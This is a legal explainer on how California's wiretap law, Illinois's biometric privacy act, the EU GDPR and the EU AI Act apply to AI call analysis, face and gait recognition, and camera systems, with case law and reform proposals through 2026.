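The FCC's ruling applies to calls that a business makes. Customers who call a business need a different law if an AI system answers, or listens while a human does. Callers in California have turned to the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. In its preamble, the drafters attributed the threat to personal liberty to "the development of new devices and techniques", which suggests that they expected more such devices and techniques to appear.

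Section 631 punishes anyone who reads or tries to learn the contents of a communication "in transit" without the consent of all parties. It also punishes anyone who helps, so a business can be liable for its supplier's eavesdropping. Section 632 prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. A person can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving harm.

A party to a conversation cannot wiretap it under section 631, because the words are addressed to that party. A pizza restaurant therefore does not eavesdrop when an employee writes down an order or when it uses a machine to take one. But the AI that transcribes, summarizes and scores customer calls usually runs on the servers of a separate company, which may want to use the conversations to improve its products. Judges have had to decide whether to treat that company as part of the restaurant or as a third party.

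Courts have developed two tests. Under the actual-use test, also called the extension test, a supplier that only processes calls for its client is an extension of the client, like a tape recorder. It becomes a third party if it uses the conversations for its own ends. Under the capability test, a supplier that could use the conversations for its own ends is a third party even if it never does.

| What the supplier can do with the calls | Actual-use test | Capability test |
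|---|---|---|
| Stores them for the client and has no means of using them | Part of the business | Part of the business |
| Could train its own models on them but has not | Part of the business | Third party |
| Trains its own models on them | Third party | Third party |

A federal judge in San Francisco adopted the capability test in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023). Section 631 already has a separate clause against using information from a wiretap, so requiring proof of use under the other clauses would add a condition the legislature left out. The case for the actual-use test is that a business may lawfully handle its own calls, and hiring a company to handle them should not turn ordinary customer service into a crime.

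### The decisions on AI call analysis

*Ambriz v. Google, LLC* was the first major test of AI customer service tools. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that Google's product can talk to callers through a "virtual agent" or support human agents during a call. Misael Ambriz sued Google after calling the phone company Verizon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it, and on 10 February 2025 the judge allowed the amended complaint to proceed. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that she followed *Javier* and held that Google's capability to use the data for its own benefit was enough for the case to continue.

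Other judges followed. Eliza Taylor sued ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes telephone and drive-through orders for restaurants, after she called Domino's. Her claim survived in August 2025 (Wilson Sonsini, *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider*, 2025). She alleged that ConverseNow "has the capability to use caller communications" to improve its products (Squire Patton Boggs, *Extra Large PII-zza*, 2025). In November, a San Diego judge applied the same test to Invoca, whose software analysed calls from AT&T's customers (Grande, *Software Provider Can't Shake Suit Over AT&T Call Recordings*, 2025). The case against Invoca depended less on the test because the plaintiffs also alleged that Invoca did use the data for itself.

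These judges were deciding only whether the cases could continue, assuming the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Companies have done better once evidence was available. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a case about a shoe company's website chat, the Ninth Circuit found no proof that the outside supplier had read any messages or tried to. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case* concludes that the ability to read messages is not enough. The ruling does not directly contradict *Ambriz*, because whether a supplier is a third party is a different question from whether it learned what somebody said. But it makes winning on capability less useful to plaintiffs. The pizza chain Papa John's also won a call-recording case before trial in June 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026).

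*The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025) points to a further obstacle. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, the Ninth Circuit held that the plaintiff could not sue in federal court because routine website tracking had caused no real harm. If actual tracking is not a harm, the mere possibility of data use looks even less like one. But a telephone conversation is more private than a visit to a shopping site, and in January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois found that secretly listening to calls was close enough to a traditional invasion of privacy to count as a real harm.

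The Illinois case, *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, failed because the plaintiff had sued only under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts a communications provider that intercepts calls "in the ordinary course of its business". RingCentral, which supplied telephone service to dental clinics, also produced live transcripts, call summaries and analysis of callers' mood. Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026) quotes the judge calling these features "critical to its pitch". Since RingCentral sold an AI-powered service, the judge treated AI analysis as part of its ordinary business, and the use of call data to improve the AI as incidental to the service.

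The exemption covers more as suppliers add functions, provided they make those functions central to what they sell. The same marketing creates legal risk in California, where lawyers search suppliers' websites for statements about training models on customers' calls. In *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, Farley and Saladrigas (2026) expect plaintiffs to favour states with their own wiretap laws.

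The newer California cases concern AI added to services people already used. One suit alleges that Google switched on Gemini "Smart features" by default to analyse messages and meetings. Others allege that doctors used AI to record appointments and that the resulting notes falsely said patients had consented. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss wiretapping claims against Otter.ai, which makes an AI notetaker for meetings. *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026) considers what the ruling may mean for similar claims about the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok.

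### Whether a 1967 law gives fair notice

Businesses object that they could not have known a 1967 wiretap statute covered their customer service software. Judges traditionally read criminal laws such as section 631 narrowly, as Edwards did with the pen register law in 1995, so that people can tell in advance what is forbidden. In *Gutierrez*, Judge Jay Bybee wrote separately that California had updated its privacy law for cordless and mobile phones but had never extended section 631 to the internet, and that judges should not extend it themselves. In a 2025 case about an eating-disorder clinic's website, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, called the Act's language "a total mess" and urged the legislature to start again.

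Defenders of the law can point to its preamble and to the California Supreme Court, which has told judges to favour the reading that gives privacy more protection. The objection is also weaker for telephone calls than for websites, because the legislature was thinking of telephones in 1967, and a company that lets an outsider listen to its customers' calls is close to the conduct it had in mind. The company can avoid liability by telling callers about the outsider and getting their consent. Farley and Saladrigas warn that the message "this call may be recorded" may not be enough if another company is analysing the call at the same time.

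Fair notice is a stronger argument against the capability test. A restaurant can easily find out that another company handles its calls, but it cannot readily check what that company's systems can do with them. Almost any cloud supplier that holds readable recordings could train a model on them, so the test risks covering nearly every supplier, much as the FCC's "potential capacity" covered nearly every phone. The comparison is inexact because the capability test only decides who counts as an outsider, and the plaintiff must still show that the outsider learned the contents of a call in transit without consent. Section 631 may therefore not cover analysis of a recording after the call, although section 632 may still apply to the recording.

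### The attempt to amend the law

Business groups asked the legislature for a broad exemption. Senate Bill 690, by Senator Anna Caballero, originally exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the Act's rules on wiretapping, recording and pen registers, and the state Senate passed it 35 to 0. The bill used the definition in California's consumer privacy law, where business purposes include customer service and analytics, so the exemption would easily have covered AI call analysis.

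Most of the pressure for California's SB 690 came from lawsuits about websites. In 2015 the state had copied the federal definition of a pen register, including the words "device or process", to regulate police requests for telephone data. In *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023), a federal judge held that a process could be software inside an app, because the definition specified the type of data but left the type of tool open. Plaintiffs then sued companies whose websites passed visitors' internet addresses to advertisers. The bill's sponsors counted about 600 lawsuits in early 2025 and 4,000 eighteen months later (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 690 (Caballero)*, 2026). The defendants included a plumber, a bakery and the Sacramento Food Bank. Their ordinary websites exposed them to damages under wording that federal agents had relied on to run phone trackers.

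The committee agreed that the pen register suits were abusive but thought the exemption far too broad, since it would also have protected companies that secretly intercepted what people said. Opponents argued that the consumer privacy law was no substitute, because it relies on people opting out, which they cannot do if they don't know about the collection. The exemption was removed at a hearing on 1 July 2026, according to Parker Poe's *Amended California Bill Would Narrow Litigants' Website Tracking Claims* (2026).

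The remaining bill, SB 690, ends private lawsuits over pen registers on websites and leaves enforcement to California's attorney general. It also applies to pending cases that began within two years before it takes effect (ZwillGen, 2026, *SB 690 Passes the California Legislature*). Both houses passed it without opposition on 28 August 2026 (Goodwin, 2026, *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits*), and Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed it (Roderick, 2026, *SB 690 Is Now Law. The CIPA Lawsuits Aren't Done Yet*). Legislators left sections 631 and 632 unchanged, so judges will still decide whether an AI supplier that could use a caller's words is an eavesdropper.

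## Biometric data defined by a list in Illinois and by function in the European Union

Californian callers had to apply a 1967 wiretap law to AI call analysis, whereas Illinois and the European Union have written specific rules for software that measures people's bodies. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lists the measurements it covers, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers data that can identify a particular person. A new camera function that falls outside either law's definition is not subject to that law's duties for biometric data.

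### The Illinois list

When Illinois passed its Act, companies were testing finger-scan payment in the state's shops, petrol stations and school cafeterias. The Illinois General Assembly found that the "full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known". It still chose a closed list, although such uncertainty is usually an argument for open wording. *740 ILCS 14/10* defines a biometric identifier as a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of the retina, iris, hand geometry or face geometry. The definition excludes photographs, demographic data, tattoo descriptions and physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. The list does not include gait or clothing.

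A second category, "biometric information", has more open wording. It covers any information that is based on a listed identifier and used to identify someone, however a company captures, converts or stores it, so a company cannot avoid the Act by turning a fingerprint into a string of digits. But because the information must be based on a listed identifier, a measurement of how somebody walks does not qualify, however accurately it identifies that person.

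Before collecting either kind of data, a private organization must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Act does not apply to state or local government agencies, so if a shop and a police department in Chicago ran the same face-matching software, the Act would require only the shop to get permission.

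Legislators amended the Act in August 2024 to accept electronic signatures and to stop people from claiming separately for every repeated scan, but they did not change the list.

### Face templates made from photographs

The exclusion of photographs caused an early dispute because the companies with the most faces had them in photographs. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), the plaintiffs sued over face templates that Google had computed from pictures on its photo service. Google argued that anything derived from an excluded photograph was also excluded, and that a scan of face geometry required the person to be present. A federal judge in Chicago rejected both arguments. The Act did not cover the picture, but its list did not specify how a company had to take its measurements, so software that measured a face in a picture was scanning face geometry.

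Illinois's closed list covered a function that companies added to pictures they already had. A company could store an album without asking anyone, but needed written permission from the people in the pictures to run the new software on it.

*Patel v. Facebook* (2019) concerned Tag Suggestions, a feature that Facebook added to its photo service in 2010. It looked for a user's friends in the photos the user uploaded and proposed their names. The federal appeals court for the western states held that creating a face template without consent was the harm that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act targeted. Facebook settled for $650 million.

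Apple tried a different defence in *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), where the plaintiffs said that its Photos app scanned the faces in users' pictures. Apple replied that it did not use the scans to identify anyone. The judge thought this reading of the Act too narrow, because the Act protects types of data that *could* identify a person, whatever the company does with them. An appeals court later vacated the judgment on other grounds.

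### *Zellmer v. Meta*

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature processed his face along with theirs. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the software detected a face, cropped the picture around it, and centred and scaled the crop. It then computed a "face signature", a string of numbers representing that image of the face. It compared the signature with stored templates, but only those of Facebook users who had enabled face recognition and were connected to the uploader. It deleted the signature immediately, whether or not it found a match.

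The trial judge had ruled for the company on the main claim because it could not realistically get consent from every stranger in every photo. The appeal judges rejected that reason because the Act protects "a person's or a customer's" data, which includes strangers' data, even if the consequences for business are harsh.

The judges ruled for the company anyway, holding that a scan of face geometry is a biometric identifier only if it can identify someone. They reasoned that an identifier, in ordinary English, is something that identifies, and that everything on the Act's list is unique to one person. They compared the Act with a federal ban on chemical weapons, which the Supreme Court had refused to apply to a woman who spread common chemicals on a rival's door knob, although the statutory definition literally covered those chemicals.

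The remaining question was whether Facebook's numerical signature could identify Zellmer. A Facebook product manager said that nobody could reverse-engineer a signature and that people without Facebook accounts were anonymous to the company. Zellmer answered that the signature could predict age and gender. The judges replied that gender only halves the pool of candidates, that age adds too little to identify anyone, and that the software had once wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman.

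The finding that Zellmer's signature could not identify him is open to doubt. The same kind of signature led Facebook to a name when a photo showed a friend who had a template. Zellmer had no template, so the ability to identify depended on the database as well as the signature. A shop with a face-matching camera could likewise argue that its signatures cannot identify most customers, because they are not on its watchlist. In *Bridges*, English judges reached the opposite result about passers-by who were not on a watchlist. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a company "collects" data that it creates and deletes almost at once.

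Goldman (2024), a law professor, points out in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* that a court based in California is not ordinarily the leading authority on an Illinois statute. Goldman expected litigation to slow down a lot if other courts followed the ruling. In its review of 2024, the law firm Perkins Coie called the decision influential. As a result, Illinois now has a functional test in addition to its list, so a new technique must be on the list and also be able to identify people.

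### Illinois cases in 2026

Recent rulings have depended less on the nature of the data than on who holds it. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*.

Apple has done worse in a class action over its Photos app, which turns each face into a set of 128 numbers. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge held that encrypted data in Apple's cloud still counts as Apple's under the Act (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). The judge removed one of the three classes of plaintiffs but largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial (Holland, 2026, *Apple can’t escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*).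 The claim is for up to $32.5 billion, based on the Act's top rate of $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*).

The two cases were at different stages, and the Apple ruling may not survive an appeal. But they suggest that a supplier can add face matching to a product in Illinois with much less risk if the templates never leave the customer's device, even though the effect on the people in the pictures may be the same.

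Courts also have to decide whether the list's exclusions cover new functions. The Act does not cover information captured from a patient in a health care setting, and an eyewear company relied on that exemption when it was sued over an online tool that lets shoppers see themselves in different glasses. The Seventh Circuit revived the suit because the lower court needed more evidence before deciding whether the exemption applied (Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*).

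Plaintiffs can also try to use broader state laws, which do not depend on such a list. Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, has added a face-recognition feature called Familiar Faces. In response to a lawsuit over the feature, the company argues that general laws cannot create biometric claims that lawmakers never authorized, and that the plaintiffs have not shown it processed their own faces (Kimery (2026), in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). If judges accept the first argument, a list in one state's statute could weaken the case for protection under general laws elsewhere, because it shows that legislators can regulate biometrics explicitly when they want to.

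Violating the Act has become less expensive. A 2026 federal appeals court ruling applied the 2024 amendment to older cases, and Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect settlements to shrink.

### The European definition

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms that person's unique identification. The definition gives facial images and fingerprint data as examples, but according to the regulation's preamble, photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow identification.

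Article 9 gives special protection to biometric data only when somebody processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. Such processing is forbidden unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Data can therefore meet the definition because it allows identification, yet fall outside this protection because the operator has another purpose.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, combined these tests in its guidelines on video devices. The data must relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and come from specific technical processing, and the purpose must be to identify a person uniquely.

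### How footage becomes biometric data

Ordinary footage usually fails the second part of that test. A recording of a shop entrance is not biometric data, even if it shows every customer's face clearly. If the shop later uses software to compute templates from the recording to recognize people, it is processing biometric data and needs an exception under Article 9, even if it has not bought a new camera or filmed anyone else.

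According to the Board, a shop can uniquely identify visitors without knowing their names. In one of the Board's examples, a system recognizes a visitor who comes back or moves to another part of the shop, so that screens there can continue the same advertising. A screen that estimates the viewer's age and gender to choose an advertisement falls outside Article 9 if it creates no templates for recognizing individuals.

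The guidelines also protect people the operator is not trying to recognize. If a hotel wants its cameras to recognize VIP guests, it needs consent from every guest the system scans, not just the VIPs. Templates that exist only for a moment still count as biometric data. Under that approach, Facebook would probably have needed an exception for Zellmer's face signature.

The European Data Protection Board advises operators to delete raw images once they have made the templates, because the images can be at least as dangerous. A template may be hard to interpret without knowing how the software made it, but anyone with the images can compute new templates. Yet the law protects the footage less than the templates. An operator that keeps its footage can build a face database later, although it would then need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

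Footage outside Article 9 is still personal data if it shows identifiable people. The operator needs a legal basis, must tell people about the filming, and may not reuse the recordings for an incompatible purpose. People can also object. By contrast, the Illinois Act does not protect data outside its list. European police follow a separate directive, which defines biometric data similarly and allows biometric processing only when strictly necessary. The dispute over Hamburg's G20 footage fell under that directive.

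### The European reform proposals

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would keep the definition of biometric data in Article 4(14) but change the rules around it.

One amendment would have narrowed the definition of "personal data" so that information was not personal for an organization with no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if someone else could. A shop that tracked unknown customers by their clothes could then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. EU governments in the Council began opposing the change in February 2026. The Council's final negotiating position keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

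Another amendment would create an exception in Article 9 for verification, such as the one-to-one comparison that unlocks a phone. The exception would not cover a shop that compares everyone at the door with a watchlist. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, would apply the exception only if the biometric data, or the means needed for the check, stayed under the person's sole control, for example on their own phone. It also added a requirement that EU or national law authorize the check.

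In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed the idea of the exception (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted the preamble to make clear that operators should use less intrusive checks where reasonable, and the February draft contains a similar sentence. France was more worried, warning in April that organizations could introduce biometrics "simply because the technology is available", as quoted in Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026). Requiring a law to authorize the check would meet part of that objection, but a national parliament could still pass a very general law.

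A third amendment would let AI developers continue processing sensitive data that is in their training data but that they do not need. They would have to take steps to avoid collecting such data and remove any they find, or protect it if removal would take disproportionate effort. In the February draft, the exception does not apply when the sensitive data is necessary for the purpose, so a company that trains a face-matching model on faces would need another exception.

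The Council of the EU announced its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on the final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, and its groups were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

### One camera, five uses

Suppose a company runs two shopping centres, one in Illinois and one in the EU, each with a camera above the entrance. Both cameras produce the same kind of images, which the company uses in five ways over several years.

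| Use | Does the Illinois Act apply? | Does the EU's special protection for biometric data apply? |
|---|---|---|
| **Recording** | No. Photographs are excluded, and nobody has measured a face. | No. The footage is ordinary personal data. |
| **Counting people** | No. Detecting that a person is there does not identify anyone. | No. The images are personal data, but the totals are not. |
| **Searching for a red jacket** | No. Clothing is not on the list. | Normally no. The search is ordinary processing of personal data. |
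| **Matching gait** | No. Gait is not on the list. | Yes, if the software measures the walk to recognize the same person again. |
| **Matching faces** | Yes for people whose templates are in the database. Doubtful for everyone else after *Zellmer*. | Yes for everyone whose face the software scans. |

The two laws treat the first three uses the same way but differ on gait, which is the clearest example of how a list ages. A walk is a behavioural characteristic, so it fits the European wording without amendment. In Illinois, the company could recognize customers by their gait without asking them until legislators added gait to the list. The company would at least know that the list did not cover gait, whereas a European operator has to judge whether its software measures a walk well enough to single out one person.

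The Illinois list covers face matching, but the Act may protect only some of the people the camera scans. In a centre with a watchlist of known shoplifters, the people on the watchlist would have a stronger claim to notice and consent than ordinary customers, which is probably not what most legislators would have chosen.

### Why clothing and emotion can escape both

A jacket is not part of anyone's body or behaviour, so a search that follows one wearer across 20 cameras uses no biometric data under either law. If the company followed the same customer by build or gait, European regulators would treat that as unique identification. The intrusion is almost the same, although most people, who can change their jackets, cannot change their walk. The company would still have to justify the jacket search under the GDPR and show that it was compatible with the original purpose of the recordings.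 In Illinois, it would have no obligations under the biometric Act.

The boundary is harder to find in practice because many tools, such as the BriefCam "appearance similarity" filter that Moirans used, do not search for clothing alone. If such software converts the whole figure into numbers, the numbers may reflect height, build and hair as well as clothing. A European regulator could then say that the software measures physical characteristics to single out one person. The operator may not know which features the software uses.

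European law can also cover data about clothing, because Article 9 protects data that reveals political opinions, trade union membership, religion or health, whatever technique produces it. A search for red jackets at a strike where the union wears red would reveal who supports the union, while the same kind of search for a lost child's coat would not.

Emotion inference software typically measures the positions of the eyebrows, eyelids and mouth, then assigns a label such as "angry". In the European Union, this is technical processing of a physical characteristic, but its purpose is to sort people into groups, which the European Data Protection Board does not regard as unique identification. Article 9 of the GDPR would apply only if the label revealed other protected information, such as a depressive illness.

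The outcome in Illinois is less certain. Measurements of the eyes and mouth look much like face geometry, so an emotion tool is closer to what the list covers than a clothing search is. The company would cite *Zellmer* and argue that its measurements cannot identify anyone. A plaintiff would answer that the measurements need only be capable of identifying someone, as the judge held in *Hazlitt*. A tool that discards the measurements and keeps only the word "angry" would be easier to defend than one that stores a detailed map of each face.

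The British Home Office asked whether a new law should cover inference and object recognition tools as well as biometrics. The EU had already regulated emotion recognition by name in its AI Act of 2024.

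## The EU AI Act: a broad definition, a fixed list of uses and systems already in place

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, defines an AI system broadly but attaches most of its duties to lists of particular uses, such as emotion recognition. A new camera function can therefore meet the definition without creating any new duty, because its use is not on a list.

The European Commission originally wanted to define AI with a list as well. Its 2021 proposal covered software built with techniques such as machine learning and statistical methods, named in an annex that the Commission could have updated. Lawmakers replaced this annex with a general description close to one from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that most regulatory definitions of AI derive from the OECD's work.

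### The seven elements

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can affect its surroundings. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind courts, divide the definition into seven elements.

| Element | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| **Machine-based** | Nothing that computes. Even quantum and biological computers count. |
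| **Varying levels of autonomy** | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| **May adapt after deployment** | Nothing, because "may" makes this optional |
| **Explicit or implicit objectives** | Very little, since training data can imply an objective |
| **Infers how to generate outputs** | Software that only follows rules people have written |
| **Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions** | Very little, since the words "such as" precede these examples |
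| **Can influence physical or virtual environments** | Purely passive systems |

Inference is therefore the main limit. The Commission accepts machine learning as inference, as well as older logic-based methods in which software draws conclusions from knowledge that experts have written down. It excludes database filters, sales dashboards, chess programs that score positions by fixed rules, and forecasts that repeat last week's average temperature. It also excludes tools that only speed up established calculations, such as a machine-learning model that helps allocate a satellite's bandwidth.

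Some of these exclusions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, yet a chess program works by searching through possible moves. The satellite tool uses machine learning, which comes first in the preamble's list of techniques that make software AI. The Commission also suggests that many years of established use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing, so a method may fall outside the Act partly because of its age.

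The boundary is clearer for most cameras. Software that sounds an alarm when a set number of pixels change follows a rule written by a person and is probably outside the definition. Software that has learned to recognise people from labelled pictures is inside it, as is modern face matching.

Critics have called the definition too vague to apply. Sun and colleagues cite Tomić and Štimac, who argue that it is mainly conceptual and that regulators also need a working definition that looks for a decision model, data and an interface. Sun and colleagues object to the unclear boundary between an AI model and the system built around it. The face-search company Clearview AI used a similar distinction when it told regulators that its matching algorithm was separate from its database of faces. By contrast, Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, calls the definition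 future-proof because it describes what systems can do, whichever type of AI they use.

The Act imposes no duties for most AI systems, as the European Commission points out, which weakens the complaint that its definition is too wide. The definition's vagueness matters more for simple tools with serious uses. If police rate suspects with a points formula that officers wrote themselves, the formula may not be an AI system, although it could affect the suspects in the same way as a learned model.

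### The prohibited and high-risk lists

Article 5 lists prohibited practices, including predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A separate category covers AI in products such as medical devices.

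The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which tests whether the system meets these requirements. A deployer, the Act's term for an organization that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and keep its logs. Deployers that are public bodies must usually also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights.

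Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. The Commission cannot add a ninth area or a new prohibition this way.

Lawmakers extended the list of prohibitions only two years after adopting the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a separate law from the proposed data protection reforms, cites technological and social developments, including the spread of apps that make fake nude images of real people. The two bans it added, one on such images made without consent and one on child sexual abuse material, have applied since 2 December 2026. A provider can break these bans without intending that use if its system foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate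 safeguards.

High-risk status under Annex III depends largely on the provider's intended purpose, which includes the uses it describes in its instructions and advertising. A manufacturer that advertises a camera's facial recognition has given it a listed purpose, even if the buyer leaves the function off. The classification is less clear if the manufacturer sells "appearance search" and never mentions identification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on circumvention. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission would assess AI components as a single system if they work together and materially influence a decision.

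A listed system is exempt from high-risk status if it only performs a task such as preparatory work and poses no significant risk, but never if it profiles people. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the exemptions would apply narrowly under the draft guidelines.

### Changes after the assessment

Under the Act, a system already on the market must be reassessed mainly when it undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The modified system is then treated as new. Recital 128 exempts systems that keep learning in use, provided that the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them.

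The provider therefore helps to decide which later changes count as substantial modifications. A broad first assessment takes more work but leaves more room for later updates, and *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes this choice as strategic. It gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer then uses the software to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, this is probably a substantial modification.

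CERRE finds smaller changes harder to classify. The retailer might rank candidates for every job it advertises or lower the shortlist cut-off in the supplier's settings menu, or the supplier might replace the underlying model. The cut-off is similar to the threshold in British police face search, where changing one number greatly altered who was wrongly matched.

Updates can also affect systems that nobody has changed. In another of CERRE's examples, hospital software scores patients' risk before surgery, and a separate alarm on the ward uses that score to set its sensitivity. A permitted update to the scoring software could make the alarm less reliable, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

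CERRE recommends leaving routine updates outside the rule, perhaps with a periodic check on whether small changes have added up to a substantial one. Without the check, a supplier could transform a system through updates that are each too small to count. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to CERRE's project, would benefit from the exclusion, though the periodic check would add to their work.

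Under Article 25, a user can also become the provider and take on the provider's duties. This happens if the user:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk

The last route needs no technical change. A company that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE is less sure about staff who use the same chatbot only to summarize CVs and then do the ranking themselves.

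The original supplier must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly stated that its system must not become high-risk. A city that ignored such a statement could be responsible for a conformity assessment without having the documents it needs to complete one.

### Systems already in use

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for products. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition still give the old cut-off date in a footnote.

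| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| **2 February 2025** | The definition and the original prohibitions |
| **2 August 2026** | Most remaining rules, including duties to inform people about some AI systems |
| **2 December 2026** | The two new prohibitions |
| **2 December 2027** | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| **2 August 2028** | High-risk rules for AI in products |
| **2 August 2030** | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

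Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus merely bought time. The second claim is largely true of Annex III, whose list the Omnibus did not shorten. The changes went further for products, because lawmakers moved most machinery out of the Act's main regime.

The Act also partly exempts older high-risk systems. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 111(2) applies the Act to a high-risk system from before the relevant date only if its design later undergoes "significant changes". The Act's prohibitions apply to older systems regardless. A public authority's older system must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed, but a shopping centre could keep using the same system indefinitely if its design did not change significantly.

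If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a model in the EU before the deadline, the exemption also covers identical units it sells afterwards. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, these later units need no additional certification. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch new functions before December 2027, even if few customers want them yet.

The Act's wording is unclear in two ways about what ends the exemption. The preamble treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but a substantial modification is judged against the system's first conformity assessment, which an exempt system never had. The article also refers only to changes in design. If a city keeps the same software but starts using it for a different listed purpose, it could argue that the design is unchanged. A regulator could answer that a substantial modification includes a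 change of purpose.

### Live and recorded faces

The Act defines "remote biometric identification" systems as those that identify people, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Its definition of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's, because the data need not be able to identify someone uniquely. Identification is "real-time" if capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. All other remote identification is "post", the Act's term for what police call retrospective facial recognition.

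| | Live | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Prohibited for police use in public places, with exceptions | High-risk but allowed |
| **Purposes** | Finding particular victims or missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, finding suspects in listed serious crimes | Any use linked to a crime, criminal proceedings, a real threat of crime or a particular missing person |
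| **Authorization** | From a court or independent authority before use, or requested within 24 hours in an emergency | For a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, before use or within 48 hours |
| **National law** | Must allow the use | May impose stricter rules |
| **Start date** | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027, or later for grandfathered systems |

Police do not need authorization under the Act to make a first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. They could compare a picture of an unknown robber with custody photographs without asking a judge, but they would need authorization to then search the city's recordings for everywhere that person had been.

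The preamble justifies stricter rules for live use on the grounds that it can make people feel constantly watched and discourage protests, and that police may act quickly on a match. Officers searching recordings have more time to check the result. But they can search weeks of footage from every camera in a city, which may reveal far more about a person than one live scan. Hamburg's data protection commissioner raised that objection to the police database of faces from the G20 summit.

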